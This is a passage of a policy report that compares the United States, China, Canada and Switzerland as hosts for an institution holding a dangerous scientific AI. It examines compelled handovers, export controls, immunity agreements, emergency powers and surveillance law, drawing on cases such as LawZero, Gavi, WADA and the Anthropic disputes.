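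The government later relaxed the order in part, and both models were available again on 1 July. A company called Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, but that left a judge little time to decide whether the letter was lawful.

A custodian that vets every user could probably comply with such a letter without shutting down, which might be worse. Because it would know which users were American, it could keep serving them and turn everyone else away. Within days, an institution that had promised equal access to all countries would serve only Americans, and its foreign staff would be locked out too.

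### The reported request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the New York Times reported a pause in cryptography research, which the National Security Agency disputes. According to the newspaper, the agency also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement of 5 December, but said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

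Whatever the agency asked for, the companies had told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public, with good reason, since the government had systems to repair. But if a custodian in the United States did the same, a government in Brazil or India would have to accept that American code-breakers might learn of a flaw in its systems before it did.

### What Beijing can demand

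Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. They must also keep secret what they learn about that work. A custodian in Shanghai could therefore receive a request for its query logs and be unable to warn the people whose questions were in them.

Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. In 2018 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, submitted a legal opinion to American regulators that the law does not let agencies force a company to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist a determined government. For a custodian, Clarke's argument is the stronger one, because founders need to know whether anyone could enforce a limit on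 the state. In 2017 the head of China's supreme court told judges to reject judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers around the world, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. Under rules from the same year, companies must report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. If a custodian in China had an AI that was good at finding such flaws, the ministry would probably want to hear about them early.

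Chinese law offers some protection against other states. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official permission, so an American warrant for a custodian's logs would be hard to enforce. Getting chips would be a serious problem, though, because of the US licence requirement for organisations headquartered in China.

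China has also proposed an international body that could one day compete for the role of custodian. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. President Xi Jinping promoted the plan that autumn at a summit of Pacific countries in South Korea. China presented the organisation as a place to coordinate AI rules and help poorer countries get access to the technology, and did not suggest that it should hold dangerous models. At the end of 2025 it was still a proposal, with no founding treaty in force.

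If such an organisation held an AI system, its members could vote on who may use it, but the servers would be in a Chinese city and many of the staff would be Chinese citizens. The treaty would have to explicitly exempt the staff and the archives from the intelligence law. Other members would still have trouble finding out whether the intelligence agencies respected the exemption, since anyone who received a secret request would have a strong incentive to keep quiet.

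### What a great power offers in return

Both countries are better than most at catching spies. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to work on Top Secret projects, and a small host might struggle to match that vetting. China's record is more brutal. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. A custodian that most feared theft by a third country would have good reason to want protection from either country's counterintelligence services.

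A custodian in the United States could also buy the best chips without an export licence, including those it would need to train a successor. It would have little trouble finding money. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million for a product the company was already selling to others. Washington could reach the custodian even if it were based abroad, so basing it in the United States would at least leave it with fewer governments to worry about.

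American courts are the best argument for choosing the United States over China. A federal judge examined the government's evidence, found it weak, and ordered the Pentagon and other agencies to stop. Anthropic criticised the administration throughout and stayed in business. But the courts did not act quickly in every case, and the models withdrawn in June became available again without a final court ruling.

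| Government action | Relief | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban and contractor boycott, 27 February | Court order suspending them, 26 March | 27 days |
| Designation under the 2018 act, 3 March | None. The D.C. Circuit refused in April and September | Nine months so far |
| Export letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Models restored, 1 July | 19 days |

These delays matter less for some kinds of compulsion than for others. A custodian could survive a 19-day shutdown, though the shutdown might harm a hospital that relied on its answers. With reserves, it could survive a longer boycott. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, but a court order could repair much of that damage.

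The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April is a further warning. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but still denied it relief because they weighed only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. A custodian could reply that its harm was not financial and that the whole world would share it. A judge might find that persuasive, but a government is most likely to demand a dangerous AI in wartime, when judges are most reluctant to overrule it.

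A forced handover would leave the courts very little time. Copying the weights might take hours, while the fastest court order in the Anthropic dispute came 17 days after the company sued. Judges can issue emergency orders sooner, but only if the custodian learns of the demand in time and is free to tell its lawyers. A court could later order the government to delete its copies, but the custodian would have no reliable way to check that it had complied.

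## Canada as host

The Canadian government is more likely to endanger a custodian by giving in to pressure from Washington than by acting on its own, whereas a custodian in the United States would mainly have to fear the host government. Canada is also home to LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit behind Scientist AI and the closest thing so far to a scientific custodian. Founders can study how LawZero gets its money and servers now, before it holds anything worth seizing.

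### LawZero's funders

LawZero started in June 2025 with about 15 researchers and US$30 million in donations, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Its launch statement promised insulation from "market and government pressures" and named its first donors. Four were American organisations: the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The fifth was Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, who gives some of his money through American charities, according to LawZero's website. LawZero later announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and a gift of computing resources from Nvidia, the American chip designer (LawZero, 2026). LawZero was therefore fairly independent of governments, but a US ban on dealing with it would have cut off most of its known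 donors.

In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which he said wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, roughly seven times the launch donations. The money will pay for more scientists and a large computing installation, according to Fortin (2026) in *ALL IN 2026*. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will help set up part of that installation in Canada. LawZero also plans an office in Berlin, which will bring some of its staff under German law.

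Growth on this scale weakens the insulation even if nobody in either government intends it. At an assumed C$250,000 a year per person, 40 staff cost C$10 million and 200 cost C$50 million. The launch donations, worth about C$41 million, would support the smaller team for four years and the larger one for about ten months. The institution would then need more money for salaries, and an official who wanted a favour could delay approving the next payment.

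Fortin's report of the announcement mentions no conditions on who may use the system or who keeps the results. The words "up to" suggest that the governments will release the money in stages, which would give them regular chances to add conditions. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) quotes Solomon as saying that the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". Ministers often say such things about research grants, but a custodian that had promised to treat all countries equally would want to know what the terms were.

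LawZero has given no detailed answer to this worry. Its website thanks "government partners" and claims insulation only from "market pressures".

In the RBC podcast interview *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, Bengio said LawZero's nonprofit form protects it from investors who would push it into the commercial race. He hoped to end up "making a deal with multiple governments" to build AIs as public goods that nobody could use to dominate others. He also told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that Canada probably couldn't afford to build frontier AI alone and should work with like-minded countries (*Evidence*, 2026).

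Having two funders helps, because if Canada attached an improper condition to its money, Germany could object and perhaps cover part of the gap. But both countries are in NATO and would probably agree on turning away a Chinese or Iranian laboratory. Bengio's plan protects the institution much better from capture by one government than from a shared demand by several allied ones.

### What Ottawa could compel

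Canada passed its Defence Production Act in 1951, a year after the American one. It mainly sets out how the government buys military supplies. The original version also gave the responsible minister sweeping emergency powers over industry. When the government tried to make those powers permanent in 1955, the opposition filibustered, and the government accepted a time limit. The present Act has no close equivalent of the US president's power to make companies fill government orders first.

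Canada could still affect a custodian through its rules on controlled goods, which are listed weapons, military equipment and the technical data for them. Anyone in Canada who handles them must register with the government and screen everyone with access. Inspectors can then enter the premises and examine records. If a good answer from the AI about missile guidance counted as technical data, the custodian would have to register, and officials would gain legal grounds to read some of its logs.

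The Emergencies Act of 1988 is a much stronger tool. It lets the cabinet take control of an industry, appropriate property and authorise searches in an "international emergency". Such an emergency must arise from intimidation, coercion or serious violence involving another country. These powers are enough to force a handover, sharing or a shutdown. The cabinet must put its declaration before Parliament within seven sitting days, and the government owes reasonable compensation to people who suffer losses. However, the orders take effect at once, and compensation would be little use to a custodian after soldiers had copied the weights.

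The federal government has used the Emergencies Act once. In February 2022, protesters against COVID rules, many of them truck drivers, blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. The cabinet declared a "public order emergency", a different category with narrower powers, and ordered banks to stop dealing with anyone who took part in the blockades. Banks froze about 280 accounts and other financial products, worth roughly C$8 million, without a court order. The cabinet ended the emergency after nine days.

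A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the cabinet had met the legal threshold, though the judge who led it reached that conclusion reluctantly. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, ruling that the situation was not a national emergency under the Act and that the measures had violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected the government's appeal in January 2026.

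These rulings should make a future cabinet more careful, and they show that Canadian judges will overrule the government on security. But the first came almost two years after the banks froze the accounts. A custodian might also have a weaker case than the protesters. The courts thought the police could have dealt with the blockades under ordinary law, whereas a foreign government's attempt to steal a dangerous AI looks much more like an international emergency.

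LawZero, or a custodian like it, might need an export permit to send something to Berlin. Under the Export and Import Permits Act, the cabinet keeps a list of controlled goods and technology, and the foreign minister decides who may export them. The cabinet can add items by order, as it did in 2024 with quantum computers and some advanced chip technology, so it could add model weights without a new law. Canada's general export rules are less restrictive for foreign staff than the American ones because they apply when technology leaves the country, not when an Indian scientist reads it in Montreal.

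Canada's secrecy rules for patents are also narrower than those of the United States. Under the Patent Act, the cabinet can keep an application secret if the invention relates to an "instrument or munition of war" and is vital to the country's defence. The American test is harm to national security. A new cipher or vaccine might fall under the American rule but not the Canadian one, although the Canadian cabinet could probably find a military use for either.

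Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* argues that Canada's main attraction is its general approach. The essay contrasts Washington's treatment of Anthropic, which relied on discretion and speed, with Canada's AI strategy of June 2026, which points towards published criteria and decisions that people can challenge. Its best evidence is a directive on automated decisions that requires federal departments to assess their systems, give notice and explain the results. The directive is a good sign of administrative habits, but it governs the government's own software and would not restrain a cabinet that wanted to take over another organisation's system.

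### Demands for data

On 3 June 2025, the day LawZero launched, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-2, a border-security bill that would also have widened "lawful access", the power of police and intelligence agencies to obtain data. It would have let police without a warrant ask anyone who serves the public whether a particular person was a customer. It would have let a minister secretly order "electronic service providers" to build the technical means for handing over data. The bill defined these providers so broadly that a custodian answering questions over the internet would probably have counted as one.

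After objections from privacy groups and opposition parties, the government moved much of the border material into another bill, C-12, and left out the lawful-access powers. It proposed a revised version of those powers in March 2026 in Bill C-22. As introduced, C-22 allows the warrantless questions to be put only to telecommunications companies and requires the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, to approve a minister's secret orders. It could also make some providers keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, for up to a year.

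The second version is clearly better for a custodian, since someone outside the cabinet would at least see a secret order. Founders should check the regulations as well as the statute, because the cabinet would decide by regulation which kinds of provider have the heaviest duties. A custodian that deletes its logs after 30 days to protect its users might have to keep part of them for twelve months. If Canada and the United States conclude a CLOUD Act agreement, American police could demand some of that data too.

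### Dependence on the United States

Canada belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Canada's member agency is the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications and defends government networks. It can also help defend an important private network if the owner asks in writing and the responsible minister agrees.

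A custodian would want that help, and much of its value would come from the Americans. When Jeffrey Delisle, a naval intelligence officer in Halifax, was selling allied secrets to Russia, the FBI reportedly alerted the Canadians. But whatever CSE's engineers learned about the custodian's network could also reach their closest partner, the National Security Agency.

Canadian law forbids CSE, the country's signals intelligence agency, to direct its spying at anyone in Canada, but it is less clear what Canada would do about spying by an ally. In 2013 the broadcaster CBC reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had run a surveillance operation during the 2010 G20 summit in Toronto, in close coordination with CSE. CSE denied asking its allies to do anything it could not legally do itself. The same uncertainty would apply to foreign scientists who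 sent questions to a custodian in Montreal.

The two countries' defence industries are close enough that the US Defense Production Act counts Canadian companies as a "domestic source", which lets Washington invest in them. Canada therefore has a lot to lose in a dispute with Washington, although this status doesn't let the president give orders to a nonprofit in Montreal. In 1999 the US State Department, worried about leaks to third countries, cut back an exemption that had let Canadian firms receive most American military goods without a licence. To satisfy the department, Canada changed its law to create the controlled-goods registration and screening rules described above, which changed how Canadian employers treat foreign-born staff. The United States restored much of the exemption in 2001.

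Canada also helps enforce American export controls. It requires a permit to send American-origin goods to a third country, even if it wouldn't otherwise control them, although a general permit covers most destinations. A custodian moving its American-designed chips from Montreal to Geneva could therefore need permission from both governments.

Trade is the most obvious source of pressure. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports went to the United States in 2024. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, a 3% levy that fell mainly on large American technology companies. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Ottawa dropped the tax, which Parliament's budget office had expected to raise about C$7 billion over five years. A government that gave up that much revenue so quickly would probably not hold out for long over a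 nonprofit's right to refuse a question.

However, dependence on the United States has become a political issue in Canada, and Ottawa is spending money to reduce it. Just Security says the 2026 strategy aims to avoid dependence, and cites Prime Minister Mark Carney's refusal to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). Bengio warned the senators in March that export controls could cut off access to foreign models overnight, and the Commerce Department did that to users of Anthropic's models three months later. A minister who surrendered a Canadian AI to Washington after that would lose political support. Dropping the digital tax carried no such risk because the tax had few supporters outside the finance ministry.

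The technical dependence will take longer to change. Jaxson Khan, who co-wrote a University of Toronto report on Canadian AI sovereignty, told an RBC podcast that chips and cloud services were the main choke points. Citing a figure from memory, he also said that about 25% of the data meant to stay in Canada passes through the United States or other countries on the way. A custodian can encrypt its traffic to deal with the routing problem, and can use firms like Hypertec and 5C instead of American cloud companies. But it can't buy Canadian versions of the best chips, and Bengio told the same podcast that there was "very little chance" of replacing them.

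### How an organisation gains immunity

The Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act of 1991 sets out the usual route to immunity in Canada. The organisation must be intergovernmental, with at least two member states, but it doesn't need a treaty. The cabinet then issues an order granting some or all of the protections in the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, including inviolable premises and archives.

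Some orders grant immunity only as far as the organisation needs it to do its job. The Supreme Court of Canada applied that test in 2013, after the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization in Nova Scotia dismissed a senior manager. The court blocked most of the manager's lawsuit because the organisation could hardly be independent if the host's judges supervised how it managed its staff. But it let the manager sue for a separation payment that the staff rules had promised.

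A World Bank case is more useful for query logs. The Bank's investigators had given Canadian police evidence of suspected bribery over a bridge in Bangladesh, and the defendants asked for more of the Bank's files. In 2016 the Supreme Court refused. It held that the Bank's "archives" meant its whole collection of stored documents, and that sharing some of them did not entitle the defendants to the rest. By the same reasoning, an immune custodian could report one alarming user to the police without exposing other users' questions. Logs fit the Court's definition of archives well. Weights are less certain, since a judge might see a working model as equipment rather than a document. The custodian should therefore ask for an order that names weights.

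LawZero doesn't currently qualify. Two states fund it, but it has no member states, and the Act makes no general provision for private nonprofits. Canada and Germany could instead found a small organisation with themselves as members, since the Act requires only two. The founders would then have immunity from Canadian courts, and both governments would vote on how to run the system. The founders should also ask for a host agreement, because the cabinet can narrow its own order without consulting Parliament, whereas Canada would violate international law by breaking an agreement.

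Montreal sheltered the International Labour Organization during the Second World War and has hosted the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, since the 1940s. ICAO has 193 member states, a host agreement, and inviolable premises and archives. In 2013 Qatar offered to build it a new headquarters in Doha, and supporters of the move complained about Canadian visas, taxes and winters. Canada lobbied the other members hard, which suggests that a host works harder to please an organisation that could move elsewhere. Qatar withdrew its offer within weeks.

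The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a closer match for a private custodian. It is a foundation under Swiss law, with its legal seat in Lausanne and its head office in Montreal, and governments and the Olympic movement each provide about half of its core funding. Canada attracted it with practical help, including a tax deduction for its foreign staff, rather than the immunity that ICAO has. In 2015 Parliament put WADA under Canada's federal privacy law, partly to reassure Europeans about athletes' data. In November 2024 the privacy commissioner, who could not have compelled ICAO to open its files, began investigating how WADA handled personal information from athletes' samples.

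WADA's Swiss registration and Canadian office also didn't prevent the United States from withholding its US$3.6 million contribution for 2024, after a dispute over the agency's handling of positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. The contribution was only about 6% of WADA's budget, so the agency kept operating. The United States lost its seat, because WADA's rules bar representatives of countries that haven't paid from its governing bodies. A custodian could adopt the same rule, provided that it could operate without any single government's contribution.

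## Switzerland as host

Swiss law on international organisations could help a custodian much more than Swiss neutrality, the usual reason for suggesting Switzerland. The law lets the government grant immunity to some bodies that are not intergovernmental, and Canada's general statute has no such provision. Neutrality would probably help the institution less than people expect.

### What neutrality requires of the state

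Part of Swiss neutrality is law and the rest is policy. The law comes mainly from the Hague Conventions of 18 October 1907. FDFA's *Neutrality* (2026), a summary by the Swiss foreign ministry, gives a neutral state's main duties when other states are at war:

- It must stay out of the fighting.
- If private companies export military equipment, it must treat all sides equally.
- It must not support any side militarily, for instance with weapons from its own stocks.
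- It must not let any side use its territory.

In return for Switzerland's neutrality, states at war must not violate its territory. The law of neutrality does not apply to civil wars, which make up most current conflicts, or to operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

These duties fall on the Swiss state, so a private custodian in Geneva could answer questions from one or both sides in a war without breaching them. The fifth of the 1907 conventions doesn't oblige a neutral state to stop private people from selling arms to a warring state or letting it use their telephone cables. But any restriction the neutral state imposes must apply equally to both sides. If the Swiss government barred the custodian from helping one army design missiles, it would have to bar the custodian from helping the other.

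Founders should be careful about using government computers. The national supercomputer in Lugano belongs to a federal university, so if a custodian ran its model there, an answer that helped one army could look like military support from the Swiss state.

The conventions give a custodian some protection against an invading army. They don't keep Swiss police out of its server room, or protect it from peacetime spying or an American ban on chip sales.

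### The sanctions against Russia and the vote of 2026

The 1907 conventions neither require nor forbid economic sanctions, so imposing them is a policy choice. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Federal Council (the seven-member Swiss government) decided to adopt the European Union's sanctions. It did so after brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. The Council was much stricter about weapons, and later that year it refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition on to Ukraine.

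*Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (Le News, 2026) reported that the group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party responded to the sanctions by launching a popular initiative to change the constitution. It would have banned sanctions against warring states, except for UN sanctions and measures to stop people from evading other countries' sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be.

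Supporters of the neutrality initiative argued that Switzerland had moved too close to the EU and NATO, according to Euronews' *How neutral should Switzerland be?* (2026). They also wanted the country to make more use of its neutrality as a mediator. The government argued in the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* that Switzerland could join sanctions and cooperate on security while staying neutral, and that doing so supported the international order. The centre-right FDP (2026) called the proposal the "Pro-Putin initiative".

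On 27 September 2026, 70.15% of voters and every canton rejected the initiative to tighten Switzerland's constitutional neutrality. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the government would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

A custodian in Geneva would therefore have to obey any further sanctions the Swiss government adopts. Even if it adopted its own rule of neutrality, it might still have to turn away a laboratory in Moscow, because answering a technical question may count as a banned service. A yes vote would have removed some of this risk, but not the risk from UN sanctions.

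Other countries also have to believe in Swiss neutrality for it to be useful. In August 2022, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying the Swiss were no longer neutral. Russian scientists might have similar doubts about a Swiss custodian, even if it treated them fairly.

### Which bodies can receive immunity

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) lists thirteen kinds of organisation to which the government may grant immunity. Many, such as embassies and arbitration tribunals, are irrelevant to a custodian. The protections include inviolable premises, property and archives; immunity from lawsuits and enforcement; tax exemptions; and the freedom to hold and transfer money. Foreign staff can also be exempt from Swiss entry and residence rules.

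Every organisation must meet four general conditions. It must have its headquarters, a branch or some activity in Switzerland. It must be a nonprofit with an internationally useful purpose, and it must work in the field of international relations. Its presence must be of "special interest to Switzerland", which gives the government wide discretion to refuse. Further conditions depend on the kind of organisation.

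| Kind of body | Further conditions | Prospects for a custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation | None in the act | Good, if states agree to create one |
| International institution | Structures like those of an intergovernmental organisation, governmental functions, and formal recognition by states, for example in a treaty, a joint policy document or a resolution of an intergovernmental body | Possible, if several states formally endorse it |
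| Quasi-governmental organisation | A majority of members that are states or public bodies, structures like those of an intergovernmental organisation, and operations in at least two states | Possible with mostly public members |
| Other international body | Close work with states or intergovernmental organisations on tasks that are normally theirs, a key role in an important field, wide recognition, and a substantial benefit from immunity | Uncertain, because the act allows this only as an exception |
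| Private non-governmental organisation | Not eligible | None without a change of structure |

Organisations under public law, as well as states, count towards the majority required of quasi-governmental organisations. A custodian could perhaps reach that majority with public universities and research agencies, without a single government as a member. For example, a custodian with five public bodies and four private foundations as members would meet the condition, but it would lose its majority if one public body left. Recruiting a few more public members than the rule requires would reduce this risk.

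A private foundation that meets none of these conditions can still settle in Switzerland. It may get a tax exemption, simpler procedures for hiring foreigners, and government subsidies. The government can also order extra police protection for it. But a prosecutor could search its offices. A federal supervisor would check that it used its money for its stated purpose and could remove its board. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private body with immunity, but it has a role under the Geneva Conventions that no new foundation could claim.

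### How Gavi obtained its agreement

Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, shows how a new organisation can gain international status in Switzerland. It started in 2000 as a partnership of governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and the Gates Foundation, without a founding treaty. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, housed its staff in Geneva. In 2009 Gavi became an independent Swiss foundation, and Switzerland recognised it as an international institution and gave it a host agreement. For years governments held 10 of the 28 seats on its board, so they did not control it.

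A custodian could copy Gavi's structure, with states, scientists and donors sharing a board. It couldn't safely wait nine years for immunity, as Gavi did, because its query logs and weights would be exposed to Swiss courts from the first day. It might ask an organisation that already has immunity to house it at first, as UNICEF housed Gavi. The United Nations telecommunications agency in Geneva is one candidate, though it might not want responsibility for a dangerous AI.

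Gavi also offered governments a concrete benefit by paying for vaccines that their health services needed. A custodian would need to provide a comparable public service, such as helping health ministries identify new diseases, to argue convincingly that it performs governmental functions. Even then, immunity wouldn't protect its income. In June 2025 the US health secretary announced that the United States would stop funding Gavi, to which the previous administration had pledged about $1.6 billion over five years.

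The details of the agreement matter as much as getting one. According to the FDFA's *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026), each organisation's agreement determines how much immunity it has. As in Canada, founders should make sure the agreement names the model weights. It should also cover copies in rented data centres.

They should also ask for an agreement rather than a one-sided grant, which a later government could reverse without breaking a contract. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007), international institutions and quasi-governmental organisations normally receive an agreement, but for "other international bodies" a decision by the government or the foreign ministry is enough.

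An act of the Swiss Federal Assembly allows the government to cancel an agreement with an organisation if it finds "abuse", but doesn't define the term. A minister might call it abuse if the custodian refused to help in a security investigation, so the agreement should define the term and send disputes about it to arbitrators. The government must also ensure that an organisation with legal immunity has a fair way to settle disputes with suppliers and staff, so the custodian would need its own arbitration system.

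### Emergency powers

Articles 184 and 185 of the Swiss constitution let the Federal Council issue emergency ordinances without parliament's prior approval to protect the country's foreign interests or to counter a serious threat to public order or security. Security ordinances lapse after six months unless the Council sends parliament a bill to replace them.

The government used these powers in March 2023 to rescue Credit Suisse, then the country's second-largest bank. An emergency ordinance on 16 March allowed extra loans to the bank. Three days later the government changed the ordinance so that UBS, a rival, could buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The financial regulator also wiped out bonds worth about 16 billion francs. In April the lower house of parliament voted against the state's financial guarantees, but the vote had no effect because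 the government had already committed the money.

In October 2025, an administrative court ruled that the regulator lacked a sufficient legal basis for wiping out the bonds, and the regulator appealed. Bondholders could still hope to recover money after two and a half years, but a custodian could not recover weights that had been copied.

An older case more closely resembles a custodian's work. In November 2007, the Federal Council used its emergency powers to order the destruction of files that investigators had seized from the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers suspected of supplying a nuclear smuggling network. The files, which were also evidence in a criminal case, included designs for nuclear weapons and for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The public learned of the order only in May 2008, and Parliament's oversight committee later criticised the destruction.

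The government had a reasonable motive, since such designs are dangerous to keep. A government could make the same argument about a scientific AI, and order its shutdown or deletion before anyone outside the cabinet knew. A private foundation could then turn only to the Swiss courts. A host agreement would make such a move harder, because an order to enter inviolable premises would break Switzerland's obligations under international law.

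### Export rules and work for foreign armies

Swiss exporters need a licence for goods, software and technology that the government lists as having both civilian and military uses. The lists largely follow those that Western exporting countries agree on. If these countries added model weights to their lists, a custodian could need a Swiss licence to send a backup abroad. Unlisted items also need a licence if the exporter knows that they are for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A custodian would want to refuse a request to export weights for that purpose anyway, but it might not recognise one.

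A Swiss law on private security services abroad requires companies in Switzerland to notify the foreign ministry before they advise or train foreign armed forces or do intelligence work in other countries. The ministry can forbid the work, for instance to protect Swiss neutrality. Parliament had mercenaries and security contractors in mind, but the custodian of a scientific AI might count as an adviser if it regularly answered a foreign defence ministry's questions. It would then have to tell the Swiss government about a client whose questions it had promised to keep secret.

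A new Swiss act will also give some protection against foreign buyers by letting the authorities block their takeovers of Swiss companies in critical sectors. The Swiss Federal Council's *Investment Screening Ordinance* (2026) is a draft of the act's detailed rules. A foundation has no shares for a foreign state to buy, but the company that runs its data centre probably does.

### Surveillance law and Proton's move

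In 2025 the government proposed a stricter surveillance ordinance for communication services. According to *VÜPF revision* (Bodoky, 2026), services with more than 5,000 users would have had to store data such as internet addresses and hand it over to identify users. Services with more than a million users would also have had to keep data such as location information for six months. Because it was an ordinance, not a statute, opponents couldn't have forced a referendum on it.

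Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, reacted before the rules were final. When it launched its AI assistant, Lumo, in July 2025, it put the servers in Germany. TechRadar's *Is Proton leaving Switzerland?* reported that the company said it was moving most of its physical infrastructure out of the country because of the legal uncertainty. According to Tom's Guide's *Proton refuses to be 'held hostage' by controversial Swiss surveillance law*, Proton planned to invest more than €100 million in the EU and another 100 million francs in facilities in Norway. Proton is keeping a presence in Switzerland, according to Heise, so Swiss authorities can still give orders to the company itself.

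The proposal also met opposition from parties on the left and right. Both houses of parliament demanded a fundamental revision, and the justice ministry ordered an outside review of the likely effects. Bodoky reported that in February 2026 the government was preparing a second consultation but had set no binding timetable. The dispute between crime-fighters and privacy companies was continuing in September, according to Zhang's *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry* (2026).

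A custodian that vetted each user might stay below 5,000 users, and it might not count as a communication service. But a custodian that served hospitals could easily pass that number, and the final text may set different limits. The government's retreat in Proton's case is encouraging, but Proton had customers, competitors and several political parties on its side. A custodian with a few hundred users might have trouble finding anyone to lobby for it.

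The Swiss intelligence service can also search internet traffic that crosses the border. In late 2025 the Federal Administrative Court found that this surveillance violates fundamental rights and gave the state five years to fix it, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025). The government wants to write new rules rather than stop the practice. The Swiss Parliament's *Bundesgesetz über den Nachrichtendienst* (2026) records that some members tried to remove the practice from the intelligence bill. Encryption would hide the content of a foreign scientist's questions, but the service might still see who contacted the custodian and how often.

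### Demands from foreign prosecutors

Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. A custodian that handed its logs directly to an American prosecutor could be committing that crime. The prosecutor would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help, which gives them a chance to refuse. An American judge may order the custodian to comply anyway, so Article 271 gives the most protection to an institution with no American office or property to seize.

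The Swiss government can make exceptions. On 28 October 2026 it began offering technology companies special permits, valid for up to two years, to send data directly to prosecutors in the EU. The permits don't cover American requests. Steiger (2026) explains in *Schweizer Tech-Unternehmen dürfen Kundendaten direkt an EU-Strafverfolgungsbehörden herausgeben* that the companies had asked for a solution because new EU rules would otherwise have forced them to break either European or Swiss law. A custodian that didn't offer its service in the EU might avoid this conflict, but it would lose many of the scientists it was meant to help.

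Swiss authorities have also ordered a handover themselves. In February 2009, American prosecutors were threatening to indict UBS for helping customers evade taxes. The Swiss financial regulator told the bank to give them the details of roughly 250 customers, despite Swiss bank secrecy. A court found the order unlawful in 2010. In 2011, more than two years after the Americans got the names, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that the danger to the bank and the economy had justified the order.

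### American tariffs and the bid for AI bodies

In August 2025, the United States imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, higher than the 31% it had announced that spring. The Swiss president had flown to Washington days earlier and come home without a deal. In November the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 15%, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

Switzerland sends less than a fifth of its goods exports to the United States and Canada about three-quarters, so on trade alone Switzerland should find it easier to refuse an American demand. But it is outside the EU and had to negotiate on its own, after the EU had obtained the 15% tariff rate in July. A Swiss minister trying to save the watch and machinery industries might well agree to let American officials inspect a custodian's logs. The EU could also exert pressure, because it buys about half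 of Swiss goods exports.

Switzerland has a strong reason to treat a custodian well, because it wants Geneva to become a centre for AI governance. In 2024 it helped launch an international network that gives researchers in poorer countries access to computing power. The UN chose Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next global AI summit there in 2027. Geneva's existing role is also at risk, because budget cuts have hit its UN agencies and other cities are trying to attract its international organisations. In 2025 the Federal Council proposed 269 million francs in support for them.

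If a group of states adopted a declaration at the summit that recognised the custodian and described its job, the declaration might count as the policy document that the Host State Act requires of an international institution. Founders would have to start drafting the declaration months ahead, and should try to get a draft host agreement before the delegates arrive. The Swiss government will want something to announce, but it will also want the United States to attend, so it may be reluctant to promise anything that Washington dislikes.

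## Treaty-based organisations and the record of CERN

If states create a custodian by treaty, they can give it on its first day the immunity that Gavi took nine years to obtain. Swiss law sets no further conditions for intergovernmental organisations, and Canada designed its immunity statute for them. The drawback is that member governments would decide who may use the AI and for what. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, has worked under a treaty since 1954, and several proposals for a shared AI laboratory are named after it.

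### What a treaty changes

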